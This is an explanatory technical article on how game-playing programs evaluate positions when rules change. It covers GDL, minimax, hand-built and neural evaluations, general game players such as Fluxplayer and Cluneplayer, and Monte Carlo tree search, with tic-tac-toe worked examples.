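# Game-playing agents under changed rules: hand-built state evaluation and pretrained networks

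## Rules, search and state evaluation

Most programs that play games such as chess, Go or tic-tac-toe have the same few parts. The rules fix what each player may do, when the game ends and who has won. A forward model is code that applies the rules. It returns the legal moves in any position and the position that follows each move. A search uses the forward model to look ahead through moves and replies. A state evaluation gives a position a number that estimates how good it is for a player, so that the search can compare positions in which nobody has won yet. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on machine learning in games, Alan Turing proposed pairing search with evaluation in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design.

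A rule change affects a program's forward model and its evaluation differently. Once someone has written down the new rules, the forward model follows from them more or less mechanically. The evaluation does not, because it is based on experience of the old game and the rules do not specify which positions are good. How much of that experience still applies depends on how the program got its evaluation and on which rule changed.

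Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all of this. In the ordinary game, two players, X and O, take turns marking squares on a three-by-three board, and the first to fill a line of three wins. In the reversed game, the first to fill a line loses. Game theorists call a game reversed in this way a misère game.

### What the rules contain

Formally, a game consists of a set of states with one initial state, the legal moves of each player in each state, a transition function that gives the next state, a set of terminal states, and a payoff for each player in each terminal state. A tic-tac-toe state consists of the contents of the nine squares and whose turn it is. Each square is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, of which 5,478 can arise in legal play.

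The Game Description Language (GDL) expresses such a definition in logic. Each GDL rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. The sign `:-` means "if", `&` means "and", `~` means "not", and words with a capital letter are variables. The rules below follow the description of tic-tac-toe in Strass (2024), in *Game Description Language*, a university lecture, with the variables renamed. A player may mark a square if the square is blank (`b`) and it is that player's turn:

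```
legal(P, mark(Row, Col)) :- true(cell(Row, Col, b)) & true(control(P))
```

A blank square that a player marks holds that player's mark in the next state:

```
next(cell(Row, Col, P)) :- does(P, mark(Row, Col)) & true(cell(Row, Col, b))
```

And X receives the full payoff of 100 if X has a line and O has none:

```
goal(x, 100) :- line(x) & ~line(o)
```

Other rules define a line, end the game when a line exists or the board is full, and give each player 50 points for a draw. GDL also needs rules for things a human reader takes for granted. For example, the description must state that marked squares keep their marks, because a fact that no `next` rule produces is false in the following state.

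The reversed game swaps the payoffs 100 and 0 and leaves everything else unchanged, including legal moves, transitions and end conditions. A program with the old forward model would therefore make only legal moves in the reversed game, but it might play very badly.

GDL can describe a great many games with about ten keywords, but its descriptions are long and slow to run. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines and chess several hundred (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013, *The International General Game Playing Competition*). Changing the size or shape of a board often means rewriting many lines (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019, *Ludii as a Competition Platform*). The forward model relies on logical inference, which is slow, and a search calls it for every position it visits. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2025) gives this inefficiency as one reason why GDL became less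 popular as newer rule languages appeared. The paper's own language compiles rules into C++ and typically runs 10 to 20 times faster than Ludii, a system with board-game concepts built into its vocabulary.

### Looking ahead with minimax

Minimax is the basic search method for games between two players with opposed interests. It assumes that each player picks their own best move. Plaat illustrates it with a tree two moves deep. The first player has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and each resulting position has a numerical score for the first player.

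| First player's move | Scores after the three replies | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The opponent wants a low score, so each move is worth the smallest number in its row. The first player takes the largest of these values, 2, by playing B. The two sixes don't affect the choice, since a competent opponent will not allow them. A program that averaged over the replies would choose C, which averages 4 while the other two moves average 3, and a competent opponent would then choose the reply worth 1.

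In tic-tac-toe, a program can run minimax to the end of every game, because there are at most 9! = 362,880 sequences of moves. It uses the payoffs at the leaves, so it needs no state evaluation, and it can play the reversed game by searching the same tree with the payoffs swapped. Both games are draws under best play. *Tic-tac-toe, the other way around!* (2014), an article in the online mathematics magazine Plus, gives a strategy that secures the draw for the first player in the reversed game. The first player takes the centre, then always plays the square opposite the opponent's last move. Any line through the centre then contains two opposite squares held by different players, so neither player can complete it. The first player can fill any other line only after the opponent has filled its mirror image and lost.

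Larger games have too many positions to search to the end. A tree in which every position offers w moves has wᵈ leaves at depth d, and Plaat puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. Visiting them all at a billionth of a second each would take 10³⁸ seconds. Alpha-beta search, a refinement of minimax that skips replies that cannot affect the result, reduces the number of leaves to roughly the square root of wᵈ at best. That doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time but still leaves it far from the end of a chess game. The program must therefore stop partway and use an estimate in place of the payoff.

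The quality of the estimate matters because minimax does not average out errors, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Plaat also notes that a static evaluation works well only in quiet positions, because it does not account for a capture on the next move. Search compensates for some of these faults, and programs that rely on search alone or evaluation alone generally play poorly.

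### Two forms of evaluation

State evaluations come in two main forms. In both of them s stands for a position and V for its estimated value.

| | Hand-parameterised evaluation | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | V(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s) | V(s; θ) |
| What people supply | The features fᵢ | The design of the network and the encoding of the position |
| What tuning or training adjusts | One weight wᵢ for each feature | All the parameters θ together |

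A hand-parameterised evaluation adds up features that people have chosen, each multiplied by a weight. Typical features in chess are material (the number and worth of the pieces), mobility (the number of available moves), king safety and control of the centre. For tic-tac-toe, let f₁ be the number of lines with two X's and a blank, minus the same count for O, and let f₂ be 1 if X holds the centre, −1 if O does and 0 otherwise. With weights of 3 and 1, the evaluation is V = 3f₁ + f₂. Suppose that X holds the centre and the top left corner while O holds the top middle square. X threatens to win on the diagonal and O has no open pair, so f₁ = 1. X holds the centre, so f₂ = 1 and V = 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4.

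In the reversed game that open pair is a disadvantage, because X must now avoid the bottom right corner. The weight on f₁ should therefore change sign. The weight on f₂ should probably stay positive, at least for the first player, who can guarantee a draw only by starting in the centre. Reversing both weights would steer X away from that square. With weights of −3 and 1, the same position scores −2. A person who understands the new game can make this change in a minute.

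A value network is a neural network trained to predict the result of a game from a position. For tic-tac-toe, it could take nine numbers, one for each square, and return a number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters θ until the output is close to the results of games that passed through similar positions. Programmers don't specify features such as open pairs or the centre. The network may learn to represent these features, along with patterns no person would have thought to write down, but it spreads them over many parameters. After the payoffs are swapped, the network still predicts who would win the ordinary game, and it has no separate weight for open pairs that a programmer could reverse.

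Reversing its output does not solve the problem either, because a position's value depends on how both players continue, and players who avoid lines play differently from players who seek them. In *Misère Connect Four is Solved*, Steele and Larremore (2024) cite a theorem that for every pair of outcomes, some game has the first outcome under normal rules and the second under misère rules, so knowing who wins a game under normal rules is not enough to determine who wins it under misère rules.

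The two forms differ in whether people choose the features or training produces them, and both can involve machine learning. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program, and the Deep Blue team both worked on automating the tuning of weights for features that people had chosen. In AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, training produced both the features and their weights. A program can also combine the two forms, as the chess-variant engine Fairy-Stockfish does. A value network is often paired with a policy network, which predicts good moves, as in DeepMind's later AlphaZero. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in its basic form needs no evaluation function and estimates positions from simulated games.

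### Kinds of rule change

A rule variant is a game made by changing some of a known game's rules. Variants differ in how much of the original game's state evaluation still applies, and tic-tac-toe has variants of each main kind.

| Change | Example in tic-tac-toe | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Play begins with an X and an O in opposite corners | Knowledge of openings; lines and threats keep their meaning |
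| Board size | A four-by-four board, still with three in a row | Weights tied to particular squares; a network built for nine inputs |
| Piece movement | After three marks each, players slide marks to neighbouring squares | The list of moves, and which threats are real |
| Winning condition | Holding all four corners also wins | Features that count only lines now miss some wins |
| Inverted objective | A line loses | The sign of some features and not of others |

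The table describes typical damage, but a change that looks slight can do much more. Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into the columns of an upright grid and try to line up four, is a win for the first player on the standard board, seven columns wide and six rows high. Steele and Larremore proved that misère Connect Four, in which lining up four loses, is a win for the second player on that board. The second player drops each piece on top of the opponent's last one, which is always possible because every column has an even number of squares. The first player therefore gets all the odd rows and the second all the even ones. This rules out vertical and diagonal fours, and the first player must eventually complete four in the bottom row, on move 37 at the latest. With a seventh row, the first player wins instead. An evaluation fitted to the six-row game would favour the wrong side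 from the first move on the seven-row board, even though the objective and the way the pieces fall are unchanged.

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses 121 two-player grid games that vary the rules of tic-tac-toe, most of which nobody had publicly proposed before. Because people and models are unlikely to have encountered these games, it is easier to tell whether they are adapting to new rules or recalling games they already know.

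### Rules that arrive at run time

In general game playing (GGP), a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, such as the Game Description Language (GDL), and must play without human help. An annual international competition, which ran from 2005 to 2016, established the standard format. A game manager sent each program the GDL rules, its role and two time limits, one for preparation and one for each move. Stephenson and colleagues give the usual limits as 30 to 120 seconds for preparation and 5 to 30 seconds per move.

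Many of the games were variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. Programmers could not write features for a game they had not seen, so early entrants used general-purpose features and set the weights during the preparation time. This approach failed for Cluneplayer, the previous year's winner, in the final of the second competition. According to Genesereth and Björnsson, the program gave heavy weight to restricting its opponent's moves. The game was a checkers variant with forced moves, and the best way Cluneplayer found to restrict its opponent was to sacrifice its own pieces.

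Other settings allow more preparation. Konen's *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) describes a framework to which programmers add games at compile time, so they can supply symmetries and useful features. Agents can also train on the game before they compete. Stephenson and colleagues, planning competitions for Ludii, distinguish agents that receive a forward model, agents that receive only the written rules, and agents that must work out both from play. The learning time they allow ranges from none to a couple of days.

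### Legal play, strength and preparation

Experiments on changed rules measure different things, and a good result on one measure does not imply a good result on another. The most basic measure is whether an agent can move legally. A program with a correct forward model can do so by construction, but a language model that reads the rules and answers directly has to be tested in each case. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) reports tests of several models given GDL rules for 35 games. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, produced exactly the right next state in about 96 percent of cases when given the move, and exactly the right set of legal moves in 84 percent. In chess the two figures were 85 and 15 percent, so a model can predict the result of a move fairly well and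 still be unreliable at listing the legal moves. One remedy is a code world model, a forward model that a language model writes as a program from a description of the rules. A planner can then list the valid moves by running the code, though only if the code is correct, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*.

Researchers often report playing strength in Elo, a rating scale that converts results between players into points. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64 percent, 200 points about 76 percent and 400 points about 91 percent. The scale measures only differences within a pool of opponents, so a rating of 2000 in one variant cannot be compared with 2000 in another, and an agent that gains many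 points against weak opponents may still be far from playing well. In a solved game, researchers can avoid this problem by testing against a perfect player. Konen's framework includes one for Connect Four.

Preparation is the measure that reports most easily leave out. Konen lists training time, time used during play and ability to win as separate measures. Preparing a value network takes mostly computing time, while preparing a hand-parameterised evaluation takes mostly human work. Plaat recounts that the teams behind Deep Blue and the checkers program Chinook spent years refining their features and weights. A formula that someone adapts to a new rule in an afternoon may owe its strength to such earlier work, just as a pretrained network owes its strength to earlier computation.

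## Deriving an evaluation function from the rules

In general game playing, a program has to build its own state evaluation during the preparation time before play. Programmers can supply general ideas in advance, such as that a piece with many moves is valuable, along with a procedure for applying them to any set of rules. After a rule change, the program runs the procedure again, so it keeps no weights from the old game. This is difficult because the rules define a win but may give little indication of how to achieve one.

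### Piece values from mobility

*Strategy Generation and Evaluation for Meta-Game Playing* (Pell, 1993) presents Metagamer, an early program of this kind. It constructs an evaluation function for a general-purpose search from the rules of any symmetric chess-like game, Pell's term for a class that includes chess, checkers, Chinese chess, shogi and tic-tac-toe. Pell also wrote a generator of new games so that Metagamer could play games its programmer had never analysed. The generator draws the board size, the types of movement and the complexity of the pieces from probability distributions, as described in *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992).

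Metagamer's evaluation includes a fixed value for each type of piece. A newsgroup post, *deriving piece values from mobility* (Pell, 1993), shows how the program calculates these values from movement alone. It places a piece on an otherwise empty board and counts the squares the piece can reach in one move. It also counts the squares the piece can reach eventually, giving less credit to those that take more moves. It takes the average and the maximum of each count over all starting squares, then adds the four numbers. A bishop can reach at most 13 squares in one move and 8.75 on average, and its maximum and average for eventual reach are 12 and 10.94, so its value is 44.7. On the same scale a pawn is worth 5.6, a knight 39.9, a rook 68.5 and a queen 95.7. This is the usual order of the chess pieces, and Metagamer derives it without playing a game.

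The same calculation works for pieces that ordinary chess lacks. When the mathematician Noam Elkies asked about such pieces, the program gave 76.7 for one that moves like either a bishop or a knight, between the values of a rook and a queen. A variant that adds this piece therefore needs no new human work. The calculation fails for a piece that moves by hopping over others, because it cannot move on an empty board. Pell notes that Metagamer gives such a piece no fixed value and counts only its moves in the current position.

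Another reader gave the example of Unambiguous Chess, in which a player may make a move only if three written characters identify it uniquely. Two knights that can reach the same square then obstruct each other, so one knight may be worth almost as much as two. Pell agreed that adding up fixed piece values has limits, but noted that these values are only one component of the evaluation. Metagamer's rule language also could not easily express the unusual rules of many variants. Still, Pell found that the program played competitively the first time it played a new game within its class.

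### Finding boards and pieces in logic

Metagamer's rule language has words for boards, pieces and captures, but GDL does not, so a chessboard in GDL is a collection of facts such as `cell(a, 1, rook)`. The organisers of the general game playing competition also scrambled the names, so a program could not look for the word "cell". *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, 2006) describes a program that recovers the missing structure from the form of the rules.

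The program first looks for successor relations, which put symbols in order. Facts such as `succ(1, 2)` and `succ(2, 3)` form a chain, and they still form one if someone replaces every symbol with a random word. Next it looks for counters, which advance one step along such a chain on every turn. A rule describes a counter if it matches this template, where `C` can be any name and `S` any successor relation the program has found:

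```
next(C(X)) :- true(C(Y)) & S(Y, X)
```

Finding a counter helps the search recognise positions it has already examined, since two identical boards otherwise look different when the move numbers differ.

To find boards, the program considers every type of fact with three arguments. On a real board, two arguments identify a square and the third gives its contents, so no square can have two contents at once. The program checks this condition in random games, which is faster than proving it. These games take the first tenth of the preparation time and visit at least 50 states. If successor relations order the rows and columns, the program can also measure distances. It classifies a symbol that never occupies more than one square at a time as a piece, and other symbols on the board as markers. A chess king is a piece, while an X in tic-tac-toe is a marker. Ordered values elsewhere in the state,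 such as an amount of money, count as quantities.

These structures provide features: the coordinates of each piece, the distances between pieces, the number of markers of each type and the size of each quantity. The program turns every feature into two candidate heuristics, which are simple state evaluations that may or may not suit the game. One gives high scores to high values of the feature and the other to low values. If V is the feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and payoffs run from 0 to 100, the two heuristics are:

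H = 1 + 98V  and  H = 1 + 98(1 − V)

Both stay between 1 and 99, so a certain win always scores higher than an estimate and a certain loss always scores lower.

Including both directions prepares the program for inverted objectives. In Othello, players turn over each other's discs, and the player with more discs at the end wins. The 2005 competition included Nothello, in which the player with fewer discs wins. The program's list already contained a heuristic for having few discs, but the program had no reliable way to select it. Kuhlmann and colleagues distributed about two dozen heuristics over almost 200 processes rather than try to extract hints from the goal conditions, which can be arbitrarily complex. Each process searched with one heuristic and suggested a move, and the program favoured suggestions from deeper searches. The researchers left a principled choice between heuristics as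 an open problem.

The program was one of three finalists among nine entrants, but a network fault kept it from participating fully in the final. In later experiments, Kuhlmann and colleagues chose one heuristic for each game themselves and tested it against players that searched without any evaluation. The heuristic player won all 15 matches of Nothello and all 15 of Hallway, a race in which players can build walls. In Farmers, a trading game for three players, it won 11 of 25, which is not significantly better than the 35 percent expected from random play. These results suggest that the candidate lists contained useful heuristics, but the experiments did not test whether the program could pick them out. For tic-tac-toe, the list would contain nothing useful, because the only features are the numbers of X's, O's and blanks, and these depend only on how many moves the players have made.

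### Payoff, control and termination

*Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) describes Cluneplayer, James Clune's program, which tests which features matter and combines them into one formula. Kuhlmann and colleagues had done neither. Cluneplayer collects expressions from the rules, on the assumption that a concise description of a game mentions what is important in it. It can interpret an expression as a number of solutions (how many black kings there are), as a distance (how far the red pieces are from the last row), or as a degree of completion (0.75 for three of the four pieces in a Connect Four line).

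To filter the resulting features, the program generates sample states by random play and calculates the stability of each feature:

stability = variance over all sampled states / mean squared change between successive states

Stability is near 1 for a feature that jumps from move to move and higher for one that changes gradually. Clune reasons that a feature that fluctuates widely is a poor basis for judging a position.

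The program then models three aspects of the game using the stable features. Payoff, P, estimates the final reward on a scale from 0 to 100. To decide whether a feature should raise or lower P, the program constructs two artificial states that differ only in that feature and applies the goal rules to both. Control, C, runs from −1 to 1 and estimates which player has more moves available. The program fits it by linear regression on states from random games. Termination, T, is a fitted estimate of the probability that the state is terminal. The evaluation combines them as follows, with weights S_C and S_P that reflect the stability of C and P and sum to 1:

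V = T × P + (1 − T) × [S_C × (50 + 50C) + S_P × P]

In cylinder checkers, the left and right edges of the board join, captures are compulsory, and the payoff depends on the difference in pieces. Ten minutes of analysis gave P = 50 + 10 × (lead in pieces), C = 0.087 × (lead in kings) + 0.042 × (lead in ordinary pieces), and T = 0.083 − 0.002 × (steps left before the limit of 50). The weights were 0.659 for control and 0.341 for payoff. If Red leads by two ordinary pieces with 30 steps left, then P = 70, C = 0.084, T = 0.023, and V is about 59.8. Losing a piece lowers both P and C, so this evaluation penalises the kind of sacrifice that lost Cluneplayer the 2006 final.

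In chess, the program found no stable feature linked to the payoff, which depends on checkmate, so its evaluation consisted entirely of control. Two hours of analysis still produced recognisable piece values. The table compares them with Metagamer's and the conventional values, all scaled so that a rook is worth 5.

| Piece | Conventional | Metagamer (Pell) | Clune's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
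| Rook | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Knight | 3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Pawn | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both programs order the pieces correctly but undervalue the queen and the pawn. A pawn has few moves, and much of its worth comes from the chance to become a queen, which these mobility figures don't measure.

Holding many discs early in a game of Othello is a poor strategy, and Clune's program avoided this by counting only discs in corners and along edges. But it gave the lower right corner a weight of 3.4 and the upper left a weight of 0.8, although the game's symmetry makes the two equivalent. The difference probably comes from chance in the sampled games.

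Clune tested the evaluations against an otherwise identical player that scored each position as if the game ended there. The derived evaluations won by average scores of 100 to 0 in chess, 100 to 10 in a racing game called Racetrack Corridor, 75 to 25 in Othello, 59 to 41 in cylinder checkers and 42 to 30 in Chinese checkers. The large margin in chess reflects a weak opponent, since almost no position in the middle of a chess game would score any points if the game stopped there. The analysis took between ten minutes and two hours on a laptop of the time, while competition entrants usually had at most two minutes.

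### Scoring a partly satisfied goal

Fluxplayer, from Dresden University of Technology, won the 2006 competition with an evaluation function derived directly from the goal rules. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1 (Schiffel and Thielscher, *Fluxplayer*, 2007). A position scores higher the closer it comes to satisfying the conditions for winning.

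If true facts count as 1, false facts count as 0, and multiplication represents "and", a line with two X's scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, the same as an empty line. Fluxplayer therefore gives a true fact a value p somewhat below 1 and a false fact the value 1 − p. But multiplying the values of many true facts then gives a small number. With p = 0.8, five true facts give 0.33, which is closer to false than to true. Fluxplayer corrects this with a threshold t, where 0.5 < t ≤ p.

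| Statement | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| A single fact | p if it holds, 1 − p if it does not |
| not A | 1 − A |
| A and B | A × B, raised to t if it is lower and A and B both exceed 0.5 |
| A or B | 1 − (degree of "not A and not B") |

True statements now score at least t, and false ones at most 1 − t. Multiplication is the simplest choice for "and", but Fluxplayer uses a function from the Yager family, 1 − ((1 − A)^q + (1 − B)^q)^(1/q), with a fixed q. Schiffel and Thielscher allow other standard functions in its place.

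The evaluation also depends on whether the game is about to end, which is desirable only if the goal is satisfied. For each possible payoff g, the program calculates:

- h(g) = degree of "goal(g) or terminal", if the position satisfies the goal for g
- h(g) = degree of "goal(g) and not terminal", if it does not

The complete evaluation weights these values by their payoffs:

h = (1 / Σg) × ⊕ [h(g) × g/100]

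The sign ⊕ combines the terms for all payoffs two at a time, using a ⊕ b = a + b − ab.

This tic-tac-toe example uses the illustrative values p = 0.8 and t = 0.6, with multiplication for "and". A line with no X's scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 for X. One X raises this to 0.032, and two X's raise it to 0.128. A complete line would score 0.512, but the threshold raises this to 0.6. In both positions below, X holds the top left corner and O holds the top middle square. In position A, X also holds the centre, which gives X two squares on a diagonal. In position B, X's second square is the middle right, and no line contains both X's.

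| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with two, one and no X's | 1, 5, 2 | 0, 5, 3 |
| X has a line | 1 − 0.872 × 0.968⁵ × 0.992² = 0.271 | 1 − 0.968⁵ × 0.992³ = 0.170 |
| O has a line | 1 − 0.968² × 0.992⁶ = 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Goal: X has a line and O has none | 0.271 × 0.893 = 0.242 | 0.170 × 0.893 = 0.152 |
| Game is not over | 0.729 × 0.893 = 0.651 | 0.830 × 0.893 = 0.741 |
| h(100): goal and not over | 0.157 | 0.113 |

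The final scores use unrounded figures. A draw requires a full board, and with six squares blank that condition has a degree of truth below 0.0001, so the table omits draws. Dividing by the sum of the payoffs, 150, would shrink both scores by the same factor. Position A scores higher because X has two marks on one line, although the program has no built-in rule that pairs are useful.

In the reversed game, X wins if O has a line and X has none. The same calculation with the new goal gives 0.051 for A and 0.066 for B, which correctly reverses their order without any human adjustment or training. The evaluation is less successful at choosing an opening move. In the reversed game, a first mark in the middle of a side scores 0.047 and one in the centre 0.042. The centre scores lower because it lies on more lines, yet it is the only opening that guarantees a draw. Where feasible, a search to the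 end of the game would correct this.

The formula has a similar weakness in the ordinary game. Moving O's mark in position A from the top middle to the bottom right corner blocks the diagonal and leaves X without a threat, but the score falls only from 0.157 to 0.150. The statement "X holds this square" is false whether the square is blank or holds an O, so the formula gives a blocked pair almost the same score as an open one.

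Fluxplayer refines the values of facts when it finds an order in the rules. For example, if a goal requires one number to exceed another on a scale of ten values and t = 0.6, missing the target by one step gives a value of 0.36, and missing it by five steps gives 0.20. The program also uses the distance between a piece and its goal square.

Schiffel and Thielscher analysed more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition to see where this approach worked. Fluxplayer scored above its own average when the goal was a specific list of facts, when the rules awarded some points for partial success, and when the goal involved a quantity. Its lead over the other top programs was particularly large in games with quantities. Its scores were only average when it used distances to goal squares. In games with 20 or more possible moves in a position, it scored below its own average but still well ahead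 of its opponents, perhaps because it searched deeper along promising moves. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the evaluation, since the programs also differed in search and speed.

### When the rules are a poor guide

Fluxplayer did badly when the facts in the goal had the same truth values in every position its search could reach. The fuzzy score is then the same for all of those positions, which gives the program no basis for choosing a move. Schiffel and Thielscher found that the terminal condition sometimes compensates for this. Many such games end when a player has no legal moves, so scoring the terminal condition roughly measures mobility. Clune's chess evaluation similarly relied only on control.

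The way the rules are written can also matter. Pentago is a game on a six-by-six board made of four quadrants that players can rotate. Its GDL description identifies a square by its quadrant and its coordinates within the quadrant. With the square's contents, that makes four arguments, so the template of Kuhlmann and colleagues, which accepts only three, would miss the board. Fluxplayer is more flexible because it tests a relation's logical properties, ignores its wording, and accepts boards with any number of dimensions. However, the value of its fuzzy "and" still depends on the order of the conditions. With the values from the tic-tac-toe example, a line of four with one mark missing scores 0.12 if the missing square comes last in the rule and 0.10 if it comes first. Łańcucki (2014), in *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery*, reviews several methods for recognising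 boards and concludes that stating the board's geometry in the rules would be better. This would remove the guesswork, but rule writers would have to supply knowledge that GDL was designed to do without.

Even a correctly identified feature may be only accidentally linked to winning, as in Cluneplayer's lost final. Checking that a feature is stable does not prevent such errors, because a feature can change smoothly and still be irrelevant. Random games are also an unreliable check, because competent players reach different positions and exploit different advantages. Łańcucki observes that methods based on analysing the rules tend to improve play in some games and hinder it in others, which makes their overall benefit hard to establish.

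One way to choose between heuristics is to use results from other games. *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (2021) investigates whether supervised learning can predict the best heuristic for a new game from its description in Ludii. Leading competition programs instead moved to simulated play, a change that *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) traces to a program called CadiaPlayer.

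### From goal rules to a neural network

Programmers fixed the form of Clune's and Fluxplayer's evaluation functions in advance, and neither function improves from one match to the next. Michulke and Thielscher (2009), in *Neural Networks for State Evaluation in General Game Playing*, remove both limits by converting the goal rules into a neural network. Their program replaces the variables in a goal rule with every possible combination of values, which produces a tree of "and" and "or" statements about individual facts. In tic-tac-toe, the bottom of the tree would contain statements such as "X holds the centre", with the eight lines one level above and the goal at the top. Each statement above the bottom level becomes a neuron.

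A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them together with a constant, and converts the sum x into an output between −1 and 1 using the function 2 / (1 + e^(−x)) − 1. True facts enter the network as 1 and false facts as −1. The weights start close to 1, or to −1 where the rule contains "not", and the constant depends on whether the neuron represents "and" or "or". If no statement in the tree has more than three parts, the settings of Michulke and Thielscher give a constant of −1.9 for a line of three. The neuron for that line then behaves as follows before any training:

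| X's on the line | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 − 1.9 = −0.9 | −0.42 |
| 1 | −1 − 1.9 = −2.9 | −0.90 |
| 0 | −3 − 1.9 = −4.9 | −0.99 |

Like Fluxplayer's formula, the untrained network scores a line higher the closer it is to completion. The outputs for one X and for none differ only slightly, and the difference shrinks further as it passes through later neurons. Under the original conversion method, which used larger weights, such differences could become too small for the computer to represent. Michulke and Thielscher therefore kept the weights small, even though this meant the neurons no longer reproduced the logic exactly.

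The program builds a network for each payoff and averages their outputs, giving more influence to higher payoffs. After a match, it trains the networks on the positions that led to the result, and this training can adjust every weight. The final position counts most, and each earlier one counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, unless the search had already proved its outcome.

The resulting evaluation is both rule-based and neural. The goal rules determine its inputs, connections and initial weights, and experience then changes the weights. Programmers can also add a hand-designed feature as another input. Plaat points out that AlphaZero, by contrast, requires people to design the input and output layers for each game. Its training also starts from random weights. If the winning condition changes, a program like Michulke and Thielscher's can rebuild its networks from the new rules and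 have a usable evaluation immediately, although it loses what it learned in the old game.

Michulke and Thielscher tested their program against Fluxplayer in Pentago and in three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, where a player needs four in a row in a four-by-four-by-four cube. They ran 300 matches with untrained networks and five series of 500 matches in which the networks learned. The table shows the neural program's average score out of 100. Fluxplayer received the rest.

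| | Pentago | Three-dimensional tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| One move ahead, untrained | 43 | 50 |
| One move ahead, learning | 74 | 50 |
| Five seconds per move, untrained | 52 | 61 |
| Five seconds per move, learning | 55 | 55 |

When the program looks only one move ahead, its play depends mostly on the evaluation. Under this condition, training made a large difference in Pentago but none in three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, where the player who moved first always won. With five seconds per move, deeper search reduced the benefit of training in Pentago, and in three-dimensional tic-tac-toe the learning program did worse than the untrained one. Michulke and Thielscher suspect overfitting, meaning that the networks fit the training matches too closely. The win rates never stabilized, although every series included a stretch of at least 20 matches in which the learning program won 70 percent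 or more.

The untrained networks suit the competition format better than the trained ones, because each game appears only once and there is no time for hundreds of practice matches. Converting the rules into a network can also become impractical in complex games. The rule for a row of five in Pentago has 21 variables, each with at least three possible values, which gives more than ten billion combinations. Michulke and Thielscher used the order of the coordinates to reduce these to the 12 rows that exist. When there is no such shortcut, their program leaves the condition to the slower logical reasoner and feeds the reasoner's answer into the network as a single input.

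## Judging positions by simulated play

A program can also evaluate a position by playing many games from it with random moves, called rollouts, and averaging the results. The player with the better position tends to win more of the rollouts, so the average works as a state evaluation that nobody has to design or train. In tic-tac-toe, for example, X's average payoff under random play is 75 out of 100 after opening in the centre, 67 after a corner and 60 after the middle of a side.

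Plaat traces the idea to Go programs. In 2003, Bouzy and Helmstetter found that a program could choose fairly reasonable moves from rollouts alone. In 2006, Rémi Coulom combined rollouts with a growing search tree and called the result Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

### Four steps and a selection formula

MCTS stores a tree of positions that starts from the current one. For each move in the tree, it records the number of tries and the average payoff. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

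1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the stored tree, using a formula to choose each one.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Simulation.** From the new position, it plays random moves to the end of the game.
4. **Backup.** It uses the final payoff to update the record of every move it selected inside the tree. It keeps no record of the random moves.

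The usual selection formula is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. The program first tries every move in a position once. After that, it selects the move a in position s with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + C × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the move's average payoff so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N(s) is the number of visits to the position. The second term is a bonus for moves with few tries, and the constant C sets its size. *CADIAPLAYER* (2009), by Björnsson and Finnsson, describes a general game player from Reykjavik University that uses C = 40 with payoffs from 0 to 100. With that value, a position with 100 visits and three moves might look like this:

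| Move | Tries | Average payoff | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 60 | 60 | 11.1 | 71.1 |
| L | 30 | 50 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| M | 10 | 45 | 27.1 | 72.1 |

The program selects M despite its having the lowest average, because ten rollouts are weak evidence. If the next rollout is a loss, M's average drops to 40.9 and its total to 66.8, so the program returns to K. If it is a win, M's total rises to 75.9 and the program tries M again.

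Over many repetitions, the formula concentrates the search on good moves. *General Game Playing*, a web page about an MCTS player, gives figures from late in a game in which players drop pieces into columns. Three of the four moves guaranteed a win, and the program tried each about 2.6 million times. It tried the fourth, which had an average payoff of 26.3, only 259 times. Only one of the three winning moves ended the game at once, but all three averaged 100. CadiaPlayer breaks such ties by multiplying the payoff by 0.999 for each move it passes on the way back up the tree, which slightly favours quicker wins.

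### What happens when the rules change

MCTS needs only a correct forward model that also returns the final payoffs. If someone changes the board, the pieces or the winning condition and updates the forward model, the next rollout follows the new rules, with no weights to revise or network to retrain.

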